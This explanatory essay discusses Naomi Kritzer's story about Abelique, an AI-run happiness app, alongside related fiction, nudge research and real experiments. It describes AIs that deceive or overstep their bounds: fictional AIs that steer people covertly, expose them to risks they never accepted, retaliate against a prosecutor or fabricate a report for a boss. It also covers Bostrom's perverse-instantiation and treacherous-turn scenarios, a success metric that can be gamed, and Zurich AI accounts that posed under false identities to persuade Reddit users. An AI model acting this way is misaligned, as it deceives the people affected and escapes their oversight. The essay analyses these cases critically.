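# Naomi Kritzer's "Better Living Through Algorithms" and the AI that nudges people for their own good

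## What happens in the story, and where did it come from?

Naomi Kritzer's *Better Living Through Algorithms* is a science fiction short story of about 5,600 words. The online magazine Clarkesworld published it in May 2023, and it won a Hugo Award the following year. It follows an office worker who installs Abelique, a phone app that gives its users daily instructions, such as when to get up, what to cook, and when to stop working. Her life improves. She later learns that an AI runs the app and that a university lab gave the AI the goal of making people happier.

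Kritzer lives in St. Paul, Minnesota, and has been selling science fiction and fantasy since 1999. Around Minneapolis and St. Paul, more people know her for her blog about local elections than for her fiction. Thousands of them consult it, often from the voting booth, to choose between candidates the news has ignored.

### The plot

Linnea, the narrator, first hears of Abelique from her friend June, who puts her phone away at their weekly lunch because the app has told her to. Their friend Margo, who writes marketing copy and tries to sell technology journalism on the side, suspects a cult. Linnea doesn't want to join, but her boss, Keith, urges everyone in the office to use the app, and she was criticized in her last review for resisting new processes. She installs it on company time and sends him a screenshot as proof.

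When Linnea ticks goals about productivity and advancement during setup, the app wipes her answers and reopens the questionnaire, with a note urging her to use Abelique for her own benefit and not her employer's. It also offers to generate a report for Keith that will make her look like "an obedient little worker bee." On her second attempt, she says she used to want to learn to draw.

Abelique's users pass its reminders on to one another by phone, and the next morning a stranger calls to wake Linnea an hour earlier than she had planned. When she tries to open Twitter, a pop-up sends her to a discussion board for artists instead. She is told to draw a dragon, draws it badly, and posts a picture of it. Another user, Yasmin, calls to welcome her. Linnea says the dragon looks like a ten-year-old drew it, and Yasmin asks how old she was when she stopped drawing for fun. She was about ten. Her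 parents had wanted her to take extra science in high school, and in college she kept to practical courses, which led to a job she dislikes and can't afford to lose. Now she draws every day. She takes the bus to work and buys a sketchbook and pencils with the money she has saved on parking. One afternoon at 5:10 a caller tells her that her job doesn't love her back and that she should go home.

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that steers people without forbidding options or changing their costs much. An example is putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria rather than banning cake. Abelique's pop-up offering Linnea drawings in place of Twitter comes close to this, but the app also gives plain orders, which aren't nudges.

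Managers who had recommended Abelique because they believed it made their staff more productive turn against it almost overnight. Keith brings Linnea a security bulletin and advises her to delete the app. She agrees that the privacy worries are valid, since Abelique has just asked for a video of her closet, but she suspects that managers really object to employees going home on time. She keeps the app and disguises it with the icon of a menstrual-cycle tracker, which Keith will never examine closely. Newspapers then publish articles about the "shadowy" people behind Abelique and profiles that make its users look like losers, and new sign-ups stop.

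Meanwhile, the app starts sending its users to meet in parks and coffee shops, where they swap phone numbers and art supplies in case the online community disappears. At one of these meetings, somebody hands Linnea a travel watercolor set. She had twice ignored the app's suggestion that she buy one, because watercolor scared her.

Margo finds out who runs Abelique. In a four-part newspaper series, she reveals that computer scientists at Temple University in Philadelphia built an AI, told it to make people happier and watched what happened. The series revives interest in the app, but for Linnea the explanation takes away some of the magic. The publicity also attracts people promoting multi-level-marketing schemes and meal-replacement shakes. One morning Linnea's wake-up call is a recorded advertisement, and she stops answering. The app asks less of people who use it less, so she drifts away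 without deciding to quit. She watches reality television in the evenings and leaves her pencils unused.

Then Linnea gets a text from Kristin, an artist she met during the weeks of bad press, who misses painting and wants company. Linnea asks whether the app suggested it, and Kristin says no. They walk through a park looking for something to paint and find four people already at work around a fountain. An older woman with a cheap pad and a box of crayons is there too, and she apologizes for intruding on what she thinks is a club. Linnea tells her it isn't one, gives her paper and a brush, and suggests that they both try something new.

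Abelique is never shut down, although its users fear a shutdown and prepare for one, and some published summaries report that it happens. The scams appear inside Abelique itself, not in copycat apps that spring up afterwards. Linnea still has the app on her phone at the end, and Kristin stopped using it because she was tired of being told what to wear and eat. The two women therefore go back to painting by choice, while the app is still available, and not to cope with losing it. The app did help bring them together, since they exchanged numbers at meetings it arranged.

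### Two earlier stories about a helpful AI

Kritzer had written about a well-meaning AI before. jenfullmoon (2023), who posted *Better Living Through Algorithms* to the discussion site MetaFilter in the month it came out, found it "somewhat reminiscent" of "Cat Pictures Please," which Kritzer published in Clarkesworld in January 2015. Its narrator is an AI that has become conscious inside a search engine without anyone knowing. It wants to be helpful and to see pictures of cats. In the opening, excerpted in StoryBundle's *Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories*, it knows where you live and where you ought to live (two neighborhoods over, near the coffee shop you like), and it is fairly sure that you are lactose intolerant. It looks for moral guidance in the Ten Commandments but finds them mostly inapplicable.

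It then sets out to improve three lives, which Kevin Spicer describes one by one in *The AI Computer as Therapist*. Stacy has untreated depression, a job she hates and a roommate who never washes the dishes. She ends up with a therapist and a job she loves. Bob is the pastor of a very conservative church who preaches against gay marriage and browses personal ads from men looking for men. The AI has gathered from research that gay men are happier once they are out, so it steers him toward men who might recognize him. One of them does, and talks Bob into telling his wife. When the AI next checks, Bob is working at a liberal church in Iowa and dating a man.

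Bethany, who is also depressed, baffles the AI. She doesn't pay her bills, and she raises money from strangers online and spends it on shoes that hurt her feet. The AI can't see why people so rarely act in their own interest, and it resigns itself to running a dating service instead. It succeeds with two of the three people it tries to help, but its success with Bob depends on luck. It exposes him to a risk he hasn't agreed to take, and things go well because the stranger who recognizes him is kind.

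The AI also reads fiction and mentions one story by name, Bruce Sterling's "Maneki Neko" (1998). It describes a benevolent AI in the story that directs people to do each other favors. It likes the story because everybody obeys the AI, which it considers wish-fulfillment.

"Maneki Neko", as printed in Lightspeed, follows Tsuyoshi Shimizu, who restores old videotapes in Tokyo and carries a pocket computer that calls him with errands. It tells him to buy a second coffee, and he gives it to a desperate-looking businessman on a bench, who is astonished that it is his favorite kind. The computer network keeps track of every favor and returns it, so strangers send Tsuyoshi's pregnant wife pickles and baby clothes. He met her because the computer urged him to go up and talk to her about Felix the Cat.

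They also retaliate when they are harmed. Louise Hashimoto, an American prosecutor, has seized a server that belonged to the network, and since then her letters have gone missing, her toilets haven't flushed and she has found gum on her chairs. Ceramic beckoning cats, which give the story its title, turn up in her handbag and her office. In one afternoon Tsuyoshi buys aftershave for a tourist and slips another of these cats into Louise's luggage, without understanding why. The tourist pours the aftershave into a hotel air vent, and Louise's bodyguard, who is violently allergic to it, breaks out in hives. Louise describes her enemy as something with a million arms and legs, all of them people. When she accuses Tsuyoshi of undermining the lawful economy, he answers that his may be better because the people in it are happier. In the end she flees with his unhappy brother to a mountain refuge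 with no computers or phones.

In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* (2011), Sterling said he wrote the story for a Tokyo magazine, as the sort of thing he might have written if he were a Japanese science fiction writer. He described it as a detailed speculation about how a gift network might look and feel, not "a moral sermon."

The three stories differ most in who knows about the AI and who does its work. In "Cat Pictures Please" nobody knows about the AI, which works without helpers on people who never asked for its help. Sterling's characters know that a network directs them, and members identify themselves by hand signals, but each sees only his own errand, and the people those errands affect may notice nothing at all. Abelique's users have signed up and know that the app is steering them, and they do most of the work themselves, from the wake-up calls to the advice about one another's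 clothes. Until Margo's articles, they don't know who started it or why.

*Better Living Through Algorithms* mentions neither of the older stories, so any influence is an inference from their similarities. The resemblance to "Maneki Neko" is close. A stranger walks up to Linnea with a set of watercolors, much as Tsuyoshi does with the coffee. But Kritzer leaves out the menace. After Louise crosses the network in "Maneki Neko", it hounds her across an ocean. When Linnea ignores Abelique for weeks, it asks less of her.

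She has also changed the kind of person who receives the instructions. Spicer is unsettled by how calmly Sterling's characters carry out requests without asking what they are for, and he argues that only the two miserable ones, Louise and the brother, seem human. He overstates this a little, since Tsuyoshi refuses an order to go to the ladies' room (the machine had mistaken him for his wife) and once calls home to ask what is going on. But Tsuyoshi never wonders whether he should be living like this, as Linnea does from the start. She lies on the questionnaire, looks for whoever is behind the app, and keeps buying colored pencils instead of the paint it recommends.

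### Why Kritzer writes hopeful futures

Kritzer talked about her liking for hopeful futures in a 2025 interview with the online magazine Strange Horizons and in *My 2025 WisCon Guest of Honor Speech* (2026), which she gave at a science fiction convention in May 2025 and posted on her blog the following February. Neither passage is about *Better Living Through Algorithms*, so they are evidence of what she generally tries to do but can't settle what she meant by this story.

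Kritzer told Strange Horizons that she writes about things she wants to imagine, and that she would rather think about somewhat brighter futures than horrifying ones. She sees a place for cautionary tales but doubts how well they work, because so many people miss the point. Her example was a well-known joke in which a technology company proudly unveils the Torment Nexus, from the novel *Please Don't Build the Torment Nexus*. She would rather point to possibilities that "look like something we could achieve." She also finds people who work together more interesting than people who set out to destroy each other. She wanted the whole community to be the character who changes in "The Year Without Sunshine," a story about a Minneapolis neighborhood that keeps a disabled resident alive through a disaster.

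Kritzer made a stronger claim in the speech, that imagined futures help bring real ones about. Change is hard, she argued, and it helps to have a picture of the destination. In the spring of 2020 she was revising *Chaos on CatNet*, a novel set in a future Minneapolis, when a police officer murdered George Floyd and parts of the city burned, including a science fiction bookstore that her characters visit. She no longer knew what city she was describing. Her friend Lyda Morehouse told her to write the Minneapolis she wanted to see. So in the novel she rebuilt the bookstore, with solar panels on the roof, and replaced the armed police with unarmed safety officers who hand out vouchers for warm coats. Five years later the bookstore had reopened at a different address, and she was still depressed about the police. She offered her claim about imagined futures as a conviction, and nothing in her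 account suggests that the novel brought the bookstore back.

Kritzer had to persevere in her own career. She sold her first novel in 2001, and it came out as two books. A trilogy followed but sold poorly, and she could not sell another book for about a decade. She told Strange Horizons that by around 2010 she was sending each new story out once and then putting it in a drawer, until Morehouse took over submitting them and pretended to be her agent. The stories began to sell again. "Cat Pictures Please" came out a few years later, and its AI later starred in the young adult novel *Catfishing on CatNet*, which many readers mistake for Kritzer's first book.

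## How does Abelique make people happier, and would it work?

Abelique makes many small decisions for its users and then gets other people to make sure they follow through. Setup takes Linnea over an hour. The app asks about her sleep, her mood, what she eats and what she wants, and it uses phone permissions she granted without much thought. It offers her goals such as reading more books and learning to paint. It never shows her fitness goals, though other users get them.

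From then on the app picks her clothes and breakfast and sends her a meal plan with a complete grocery list. She worries that the bill will double, but it comes to what she usually spends. Much of the app's advice is to stop doing something, such as scrolling Twitter, driving or staying late at the office. Such advice is unusual. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) describes research in which both people and AI chatbots were far more likely to suggest adding an activity than dropping one, which can leave someone more overwhelmed.

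June explains that nobody goes to bed just because a reminder pops up on a screen, so users deliver the app's reminders through a phone tree. Linnea becomes a caller after two weeks. The app dials for her, switches on the speakerphone and scrolls a script up the screen. On her first call, she reminds a groggy stranger about a dentist appointment, and the call is over before she has time to feel nervous. She gets a notification when one of her reminders works.

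Users do bigger favors for each other too. Linnea draws an octopus for somebody's small child, and because she hates going to the post office, she hands the drawing to a person on the train who mails it for her. The app's outfit recommendations, based on a video of your closet, actually come from other users who are good at clothes.

The app is free for thirty days. After that it rounds each purchase up to the next dollar. If the price is closer to that dollar than to the one below, the app keeps the difference, such as five cents on a $3.95 purchase. Otherwise the difference goes into the user's savings account, such as 75 cents on a $1.25 purchase. Users who keep up with their calls and errands may also get a coffee card in a rough week. Several people have quit their jobs, or lost them for leaving on time, and the app has paid their bills until they found new work.

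Kritzer never explains where this money comes from, and the rounding would raise little. Suppose a user makes sixty purchases a month and prices end in every number of cents equally often. The app would collect about 25 cents each on half of them, or $7.50 a month. Covering one person's expenses of $2,000 would take a month's contributions from roughly 270 users.

### Which parts are nudges?

Nudges leave people's options and costs mostly unchanged, so only some of what Abelique does counts as nudging. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* also excludes direct rewards such as money, which would rule out Abelique's payments to some of its users.

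| What Abelique does | Kind of influence | Is it a nudge? |
|---|---|---|
| Offers artists' drawings when Linnea opens Twitter | Suggestion | Yes, if she can still reach Twitter easily |
| Supplies a ready-made menu and grocery list | Suggestion | Yes, because she can ignore it and buy what she likes |
| Has volunteers call at bedtime and in the morning | Social commitment | Partly: the reminder is a nudge, but refusing a person is awkward |
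| Gives users tasks to do for each other | Social commitment | No, because other people come to depend on them |
| Moves small change into savings | Payment | Close to one, since the user agrees once and the saving then happens by itself |
| Pays the bills of people who leave their jobs | Payment | No, because it changes what quitting costs |
| Shows some goals during setup and leaves out others | Control of information | Partly, although hiding an option comes close to removing it |
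| Offers Linnea a report that will make her look obedient to Keith | Control of information | No, because it misleads him |

The phone calls are the hardest feature to classify. Researchers generally count reminders as nudges, and a call telling you that it's bedtime is a reminder. But a volunteer makes the call, and most people find it harder to let down a person than to dismiss a notification. Linnea feels the same pressure as a caller. She would put off her first call if she didn't know that a stranger might be relying on her to wake them up.

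### How the lab finds out what helps

Margo learns the lab's method from people who worked on the project. The AI started from published findings, for instance that people are happier if they spend time outside and get enough sleep. It then tracked how much each intervention helped and used the results to improve the app. The lab found that people felt better wearing things they thought of as special, and that color didn't matter. Linnea guesses that Abelique suggests her yellow scarf because bright colors improve mood, but it suggests bright colors to her because she keeps buying bright clothes and leaving them in the closet. Margo thinks the lab's biggest finding is that people are happier when they have a community, though she also thinks everyone already knew that.

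According to a former graduate student, the researchers always asked which of two good things makes people happier, and never whether they could make people unhappy. Abelique looks like an adaptive experiment, which uses results as they arrive to decide what to offer each person next. Kritzer doesn't say whether the lab assigned people to the options at random. Without random assignment, the lab would struggle to tell whether walks make people happier, because people who are already happy may be more likely to take them.

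A comparison like this can miss that some people are better off with the activity that scores lower on average. In an example with invented numbers, the app tells a randomly chosen half of its users to walk at lunch and the other half to draw, and everyone scores their mood that afternoon from 0 to 10. Six people in ten would score 8 after a walk and 5 after drawing. The other four would score 5 after a walk and 7 after drawing. The average is (0.6 × 8) + (0.4 × 5) = 6.8 for the walkers and (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 7) = 5.8 for those who draw, so walking scores one point higher.

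If the app then sends everybody for a walk, four in ten users end up two points worse off than they would have been with drawing. Giving each person the activity that suits them would raise the average to 7.6. The trial can't identify the people who should be drawing, because each user tried only one activity. An adaptive experiment could make this worse if it moved everyone to walking as soon as walking pulled ahead, because it would stop collecting the results that might have revealed the minority who do better with drawing.

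The lab could have each user alternate between the two kinds of lunch, but mood varies so much anyway that a single lunch would be weak evidence. If mood varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, eight lunches of each kind would measure the difference for one person with a standard error of about 1 point. A real difference of 2 points would be barely detectable after more than three weeks of workday lunches. It would be quicker to use what people have already told the app. For example, Linnea's answer about drawing is a good clue about where to send her.

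### Can you just tell an AI to make people happy?

June doesn't think so. When Margo describes the project, June objects that the researchers must have given the AI more specific instructions than that. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what could go wrong. An AI far more intelligent than people has the goal of making us happy, and it achieves this by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains. He called this "perverse instantiation", meaning that the AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never intended. The AI may understand exactly what they meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

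Margo tells June that the AI had plenty of research to start from. In effect, it began with a list of things known to be good for people, which didn't include electrodes. This protects users only as long as the AI can't add to the list. Abelique already goes well beyond sleep and fresh air when it tells a woman to quit her job.

The human callers are another safeguard, because a volunteer who saw something sinister in her script would probably refuse to read it. She would be much less likely to object to one harmless-looking step in a harmful plan. Tsuyoshi takes such a step in "Maneki Neko" when he buys the aftershave that disables Louise's bodyguard. A machine can also take a caller's place, as in Kritzer's story, where the wake-up call that finally puts Linnea off the app is a recording.

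Users can also say no, as Linnea does to buying watercolors. But being free to refuse protects her partly because the AI isn't especially persuasive. If a system were much more persuasive, hardly anyone might refuse, even though everyone was free to.

An AI could also appear to succeed without using electrodes or being very intelligent. The story doesn't say how the lab measures success. If the lab uses the average mood of active users, that average goes up whenever an unhappy person stops using the app, and Linnea's evenings of reality television wouldn't count against the AI.

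Bostrom also explained why good behavior by a weak system is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the best it can do is to be useful, so the sponsor grows more pleased with it as it gets smarter, until it is smart enough to use the electrodes. Abelique is still at the stage where the best it can do is to be useful. Human callers and the freedom to refuse would not be enough to constrain a far more capable system, because both rely on people noticing that something is wrong. A fixed menu would be a stronger safeguard, but only if the AI could not change it or get around whatever enforced it.

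### Do nudges work?

Most of the evidence on steering people gently comes from trials of nudges. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. An effect that size would put the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of those who weren't nudged.

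They also found moderate publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to get published more often than others. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) argued that the bias was severe. They reanalyzed the data by combining several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04, and the evidence was about evenly balanced between a small effect and none. For nudges that help people act on their intentions, which include reminders, the estimate dropped from 0.22 to 0.01. The estimate for changes to how options are arranged was higher, at 0.12, but very uncertain.

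These averages can mislead in the same way as the one for lunchtime walks. Maier and colleagues acknowledged that some nudges might work even if the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) calculates that the positive effects in their model still average 0.26, and that the overall figure is close to zero because the model infers many negative effects that nobody published. Those results may exist, but the model infers them partly because it assumes that effects are spread evenly on either side of the average.

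One of the studies behind these numbers tested something very like Abelique's bedtime reminder. *Meaningless Means #1*, by Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), examined the trial with the largest effect for reminders. The trial randomly assigned 46 high school students to get either two texts a day about going to bed on time or none, and used sleep monitors to record how long they slept. Overall, the texts made no detectable difference. Sleep improved significantly only among the 20 white students, and Mertens and colleagues included only that result. The trial was too small to be conclusive, but it gives some support to June's view that people need more than a message to get them to bed.

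Larger trials suggest that nudges have an effect, but usually a small one. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge studies published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two nudge units, which test such methods for governments. Publication bias was much less of a concern in the units' trials because the researchers had access to the complete records. Nudges increased take-up by 1.4 percentage points in those trials, which covered 23 million people, compared with 8.7 points in the journal studies.

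Abelique has an advantage over many of these programs because it asks people what they want before steering them. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favors. The paper also suggests why Abelique might struggle. It describes a synthesis of fourteen meta-analyses in which the average effect was 0.45 for environmental choices but only 0.17 for health, where it could not be distinguished from zero. Many environmental choices are made only once, while exercise and a healthy diet take effort every day. This is only a possible explanation, because the difference between the fields was not statistically reliable. It does fit the story, in which the calls come every day and Linnea's pencils go unused once she stops answering them.

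### Does advice from an AI make people happier?

The best evidence that people will do what an AI suggests is a randomized trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked with the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave the control group tips about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Even when acting on the advice would have serious consequences, more than 60% reported following it.

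The conversation didn't make people any happier than a conversation about hobbies did. Immediately afterward, their well-being was slightly lower than the control group's, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, and people who are ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better anyway. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show that either kind was useless. The comparison is almost encouraging for Abelique, because getting people to take up a hobby is a large part of what the app does.

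People don't follow every suggestion an AI makes. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people took an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Abelique usually gives Linnea no reasons, but she goes along with it because its earlier suggestions turned out well.

A trial of a real well-being app had better results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges either to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to wait. Flourish has an AI coach that asks users how they are feeling and suggests activities such as a nature walk, journaling or complimenting someone. By the sixth week, its users reported more positive feelings than the waiting group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among app users. The app had no significant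 effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

These gains are modest, and there are reasons to doubt them. The students knew whether they had the app, and people may report feeling better just because they were given something new. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of similar systems, found mixed results in health settings, with somewhat more consistent benefits for short-term changes in behavior.

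Flourish encourages its users to contact other people, and Cachia and colleagues suspect that this helped with loneliness, but they didn't test it separately. Contact with people may matter a good deal. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, for about a year. It linked sustained companionship with an AI to less contact with people, and through that to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and the study didn't assign them to use the chatbots, so the link may not be causal. Abelique's AI puts people in contact with each other and does very little of the talking itself.

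Neither Luettgau and colleagues nor Cachia and colleagues tested that part of the design. Their participants didn't make or receive volunteer wake-up calls, and no app paid their rent or sent them to a park to swap art supplies. The phone tree would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could show one group of users a bedtime message on their screens, have volunteers read the same message to a second group over the phone, and compare how long each group slept. A third group could both make and receive calls, because some of the benefit may come from being useful to somebody else.

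## Does Abelique manipulate its users, and should they trust it?

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether it also has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that it does, at least online, where they define it as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. It can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to people's control over their own lives.

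Thaler and Sunstein offer a different test in *Nudge*, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this publicity test, a government shouldn't adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its own citizens. Abelique would pass if the lab could openly defend its conduct to the people it affects, though the lab wouldn't have to announce every suggestion in advance.

### Applying the two tests

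Abelique influences Linnea mostly in the open, through pop-ups and callers that tell her what it wants her to do. A manipulator would be unlikely to include its note about answering for her own benefit, because the note prompts her to think about whose interests she is serving.

The more personal calls are harder to judge. Yasmin phones on the first day, and when Linnea blurts out that she may have made a mistake, Yasmin tells her that this is why they call. The call targets a moment of doubt, but Yasmin admits it. The caller who sends Linnea home at 5:10 recommends the salade niçoise on Linnea's menu and adds that this is her own opinion, because she ate it the day before. The AI may have chosen this caller because of what she had eaten, though Kritzer doesn't say. If so, Linnea heard a sincere recommendation without knowing that a machine had arranged it. That would be about as close as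 the app comes to covertly influencing her decisions.

The app hides the lab, the AI and the experiment. A user knows that a caller wants her in bed by nine and can decide whether to go, so the influence is visible. But she doesn't know that a computer is comparing her sleep with other people's, so she can't take that into account. Whether the influence counts as covert depends on how much of it has to be visible, and a user who would have refused to join an experiment has good reason to say that too much was hidden.

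Margo's articles put the publicity test into practice. Interest in Abelique grows sharply once people know what it is, so its advice about sleep and fresh air passes easily. But the new users aren't the people the lab studied without telling them, and the professors refuse to speak to Margo. The report that makes Linnea look obedient fails the test outright, because Keith is one of the people it affects and it works only if he doesn't know what it is.

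On balance, Abelique rarely manipulates its users, but it does mislead them about what they have joined. Similarly, a patient might freely take a pill that a doctor openly prescribed, but would have reason to complain if the doctor hadn't mentioned that it was part of a trial.

### The case for trusting it

The best argument that Abelique isn't manipulative is that it doesn't pressure Linnea, even when it could gain by doing so. She can turn down its suggestions without penalty, and it asks less of her as she loses interest, whereas many commercial apps send more notifications to people who start using them less.

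Abelique also sides with users against their employers, to its own disadvantage. Some managers suggest bonuses for staff who use it, and it could keep them happy by getting more work out of people. Instead, when Keith is off-site for an afternoon, it tells Linnea to take a leisurely lunch, go for a walk and draw for fifteen minutes. It keeps sending people home on time, and the managers turn against it.

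Other details support this. The app reminds Linnea to pick up her antidepressants and stays out of her love life. When users fear a shutdown, it helps them swap phone numbers, which makes it easier for them to do without the app. A company that wanted to keep people hooked would have little reason to do that.

### The case against

Nobody gave informed consent, which means agreeing to take part in a study while knowing that it is one and what it involves. Linnea clicks a consent button, but it authorizes payments. Margo could have pressed the lab on this in her series, but Linnea says it "kind of glossed over the ethics". The former graduate student says the lab only compared good things, which would mean the experiment wasn't cruel, but people can reasonably refuse to take part in even a harmless experiment.

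The lab could have asked users for permission during setup, with a few sentences explaining that an AI chooses the suggestions, that different people get different ones and that anyone can leave. This probably wouldn't have spoiled the results, because everyone being compared would have read the same notice.

Abelique's data is intimate, and strangers see some of it. The volunteer who wakes you may know about your dentist appointment, and another may ask whether you have showered today. The app also has information on where Keith will be all afternoon, presumably because he uses it too. If so, it is using one person's data to help another avoid him, and a different owner could use the same system against Linnea. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a paper by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, opens with reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless."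 Abelique gives coffee cards to people who are having a rough week, which also requires a company to know when people are feeling low.

The advice to quit a job is the most serious problem, and it weakens the claim that users can refuse without penalty. Linnea has a salary and can ignore the app. A woman who resigned on its advice and now relies on it to pay her bills may not feel free to skip a call, since the money goes to users who keep up with their tasks. Kritzer doesn't say whether the payments would stop if she did, and the woman has no way of knowing.

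Users can't check what the app is for. Before Margo's series, people on Reddit guess that Apple, the Scientologists, the Chinese government or a mattress company is behind it. Getting a good chowder recipe from the app doesn't help them rule out any of these theories. Even after the series, users can't tell whether the lab might change the AI's goal.

Users can reasonably trust Abelique with small things they can judge for themselves. If dinner is bad, Linnea will find out that evening and can cook something else the next day. Quitting a job is hard to reverse, and a run of good dinners is little evidence that the app is right about somebody's career.

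### Two experiments on people who didn't know

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread online. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. Facebook hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were tiny, and changes in wording may not reflect how people felt.

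The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern but didn't retract the paper. The journal said the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out, although Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the US rules for research on people. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that such experiments have unknown consequences for the people in them. They studied the same question by observing Twitter users for a week without changing what anyone saw.

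From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how they randomly assigned each of 1,061 posts to one of three kinds of AI reply. The first AI saw only the post. The second also received a separate AI's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The third had trained on earlier replies that won deltas.

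The researchers left out posts that had since disappeared, which left 478. The three kinds of AI reply earned deltas at rates of 17%, 18% and 9%, respectively, compared with 3% for human replies. Profiling the posters made no clear difference. The comparison favors the AI, because the human figure covers everyone who joined in, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. But the first two kinds also beat more than 95% of the forum's experienced debaters. The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%, so the success rate depends heavily on which comments one counts.

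The AI's accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. The forum's moderators, whose rules ban AI comments, told members about the experiment in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Within days, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it had opened an investigation and said the results would not be published. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

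Abelique is more open than either experiment. Facebook's users didn't know anyone was trying to affect their mood. The Reddit users had asked for counterarguments, but they weren't told that some came from a machine with an invented life story. Abelique's users know that the app is steering them, and until the spammers arrive, their callers are real people. The lab never tries to make anyone feel worse, which Facebook was prepared to do. But Abelique affects much more of people's lives. Facebook changed which posts people saw for a week, while Abelique influences its users' sleep, meals and work for months.

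The Zurich researchers also had a better excuse for secrecy, because people might have argued differently if they had known they were talking to a machine, but even they had alternatives. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. A commenter on the article, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested asking people to approve the type of secret without revealing its details. Abelique could likewise ask new users to accept tests that it would explain only afterward.

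### Would good advice stop people thinking?

Even if users consented, they could become dependent, losing the habit or ability to decide for themselves because an adviser decides so well. Scott Alexander's fable about this risk, now known as "The Whispering Earring," appeared in his blog post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012). The earring whispers advice that is always better than anything its wearer would have come up with. Its first advice is always to take it off, and it never repeats that suggestion.

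The earring starts with major life decisions and moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts, which is roughly where Abelique begins. Eventually it dictates individual muscle movements, and the wearer obeys by reflex. Wearers become rich and well loved, and none of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following its advice. But when they die, the priests who prepare the bodies find that the neocortex, which handles reasoning and planning, has wasted away.

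One reader commented that if a life is going so well, it hardly matters who is living it. Alexander replied by asking whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat their brain, absorb their goals and then live a better version of their life. Others thought the shrunken brain made the choice too easy. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”*, an essay that disputes the common reading, summarizes that reading as a warning against handing your agency to "a benevolent-seeming optimizer." The fable can't show that good advice has this effect, because Alexander made the effect up. It does show that an adviser could be open, accurate and easy to refuse and still do harm.

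Another reader said it would depend on whether people learn faster with the earring or without it. This is a useful question to ask about Linnea. Abelique chooses her clothes and plans her meals, so she gets little practice at either. But since it can't draw for her, it only gets her to sit down and do it herself, and she improves.

The narrator's drawing habit depended on Abelique's prompts and lapses along with the app. Later she wonders whether she needed an app to tell her to buy flowers. But she wasn't drawing before Abelique either, so she is no worse at running her life than she was then. She has also kept what she learned, and can see what is good in her old sketchbooks and notice shadows and tiny violets in the park. She needs a text from Kristin to get her out there, but relying on a friend for encouragement doesn't suggest that her mind has withered.

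Linnea has a job and friends, so losing the app would probably do her little harm. One of the hostile newspaper profiles is about a former prisoner who is struggling to stay sober and finds Abelique helpful because prison left him reliant on an imposed routine. If his wake-up call turned into an advertisement, he could lose the routine that helps him stay sober. Depending on the app may still be good for him if it keeps working, but the lab has never promised him that it will.

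### Reliance on real assistants

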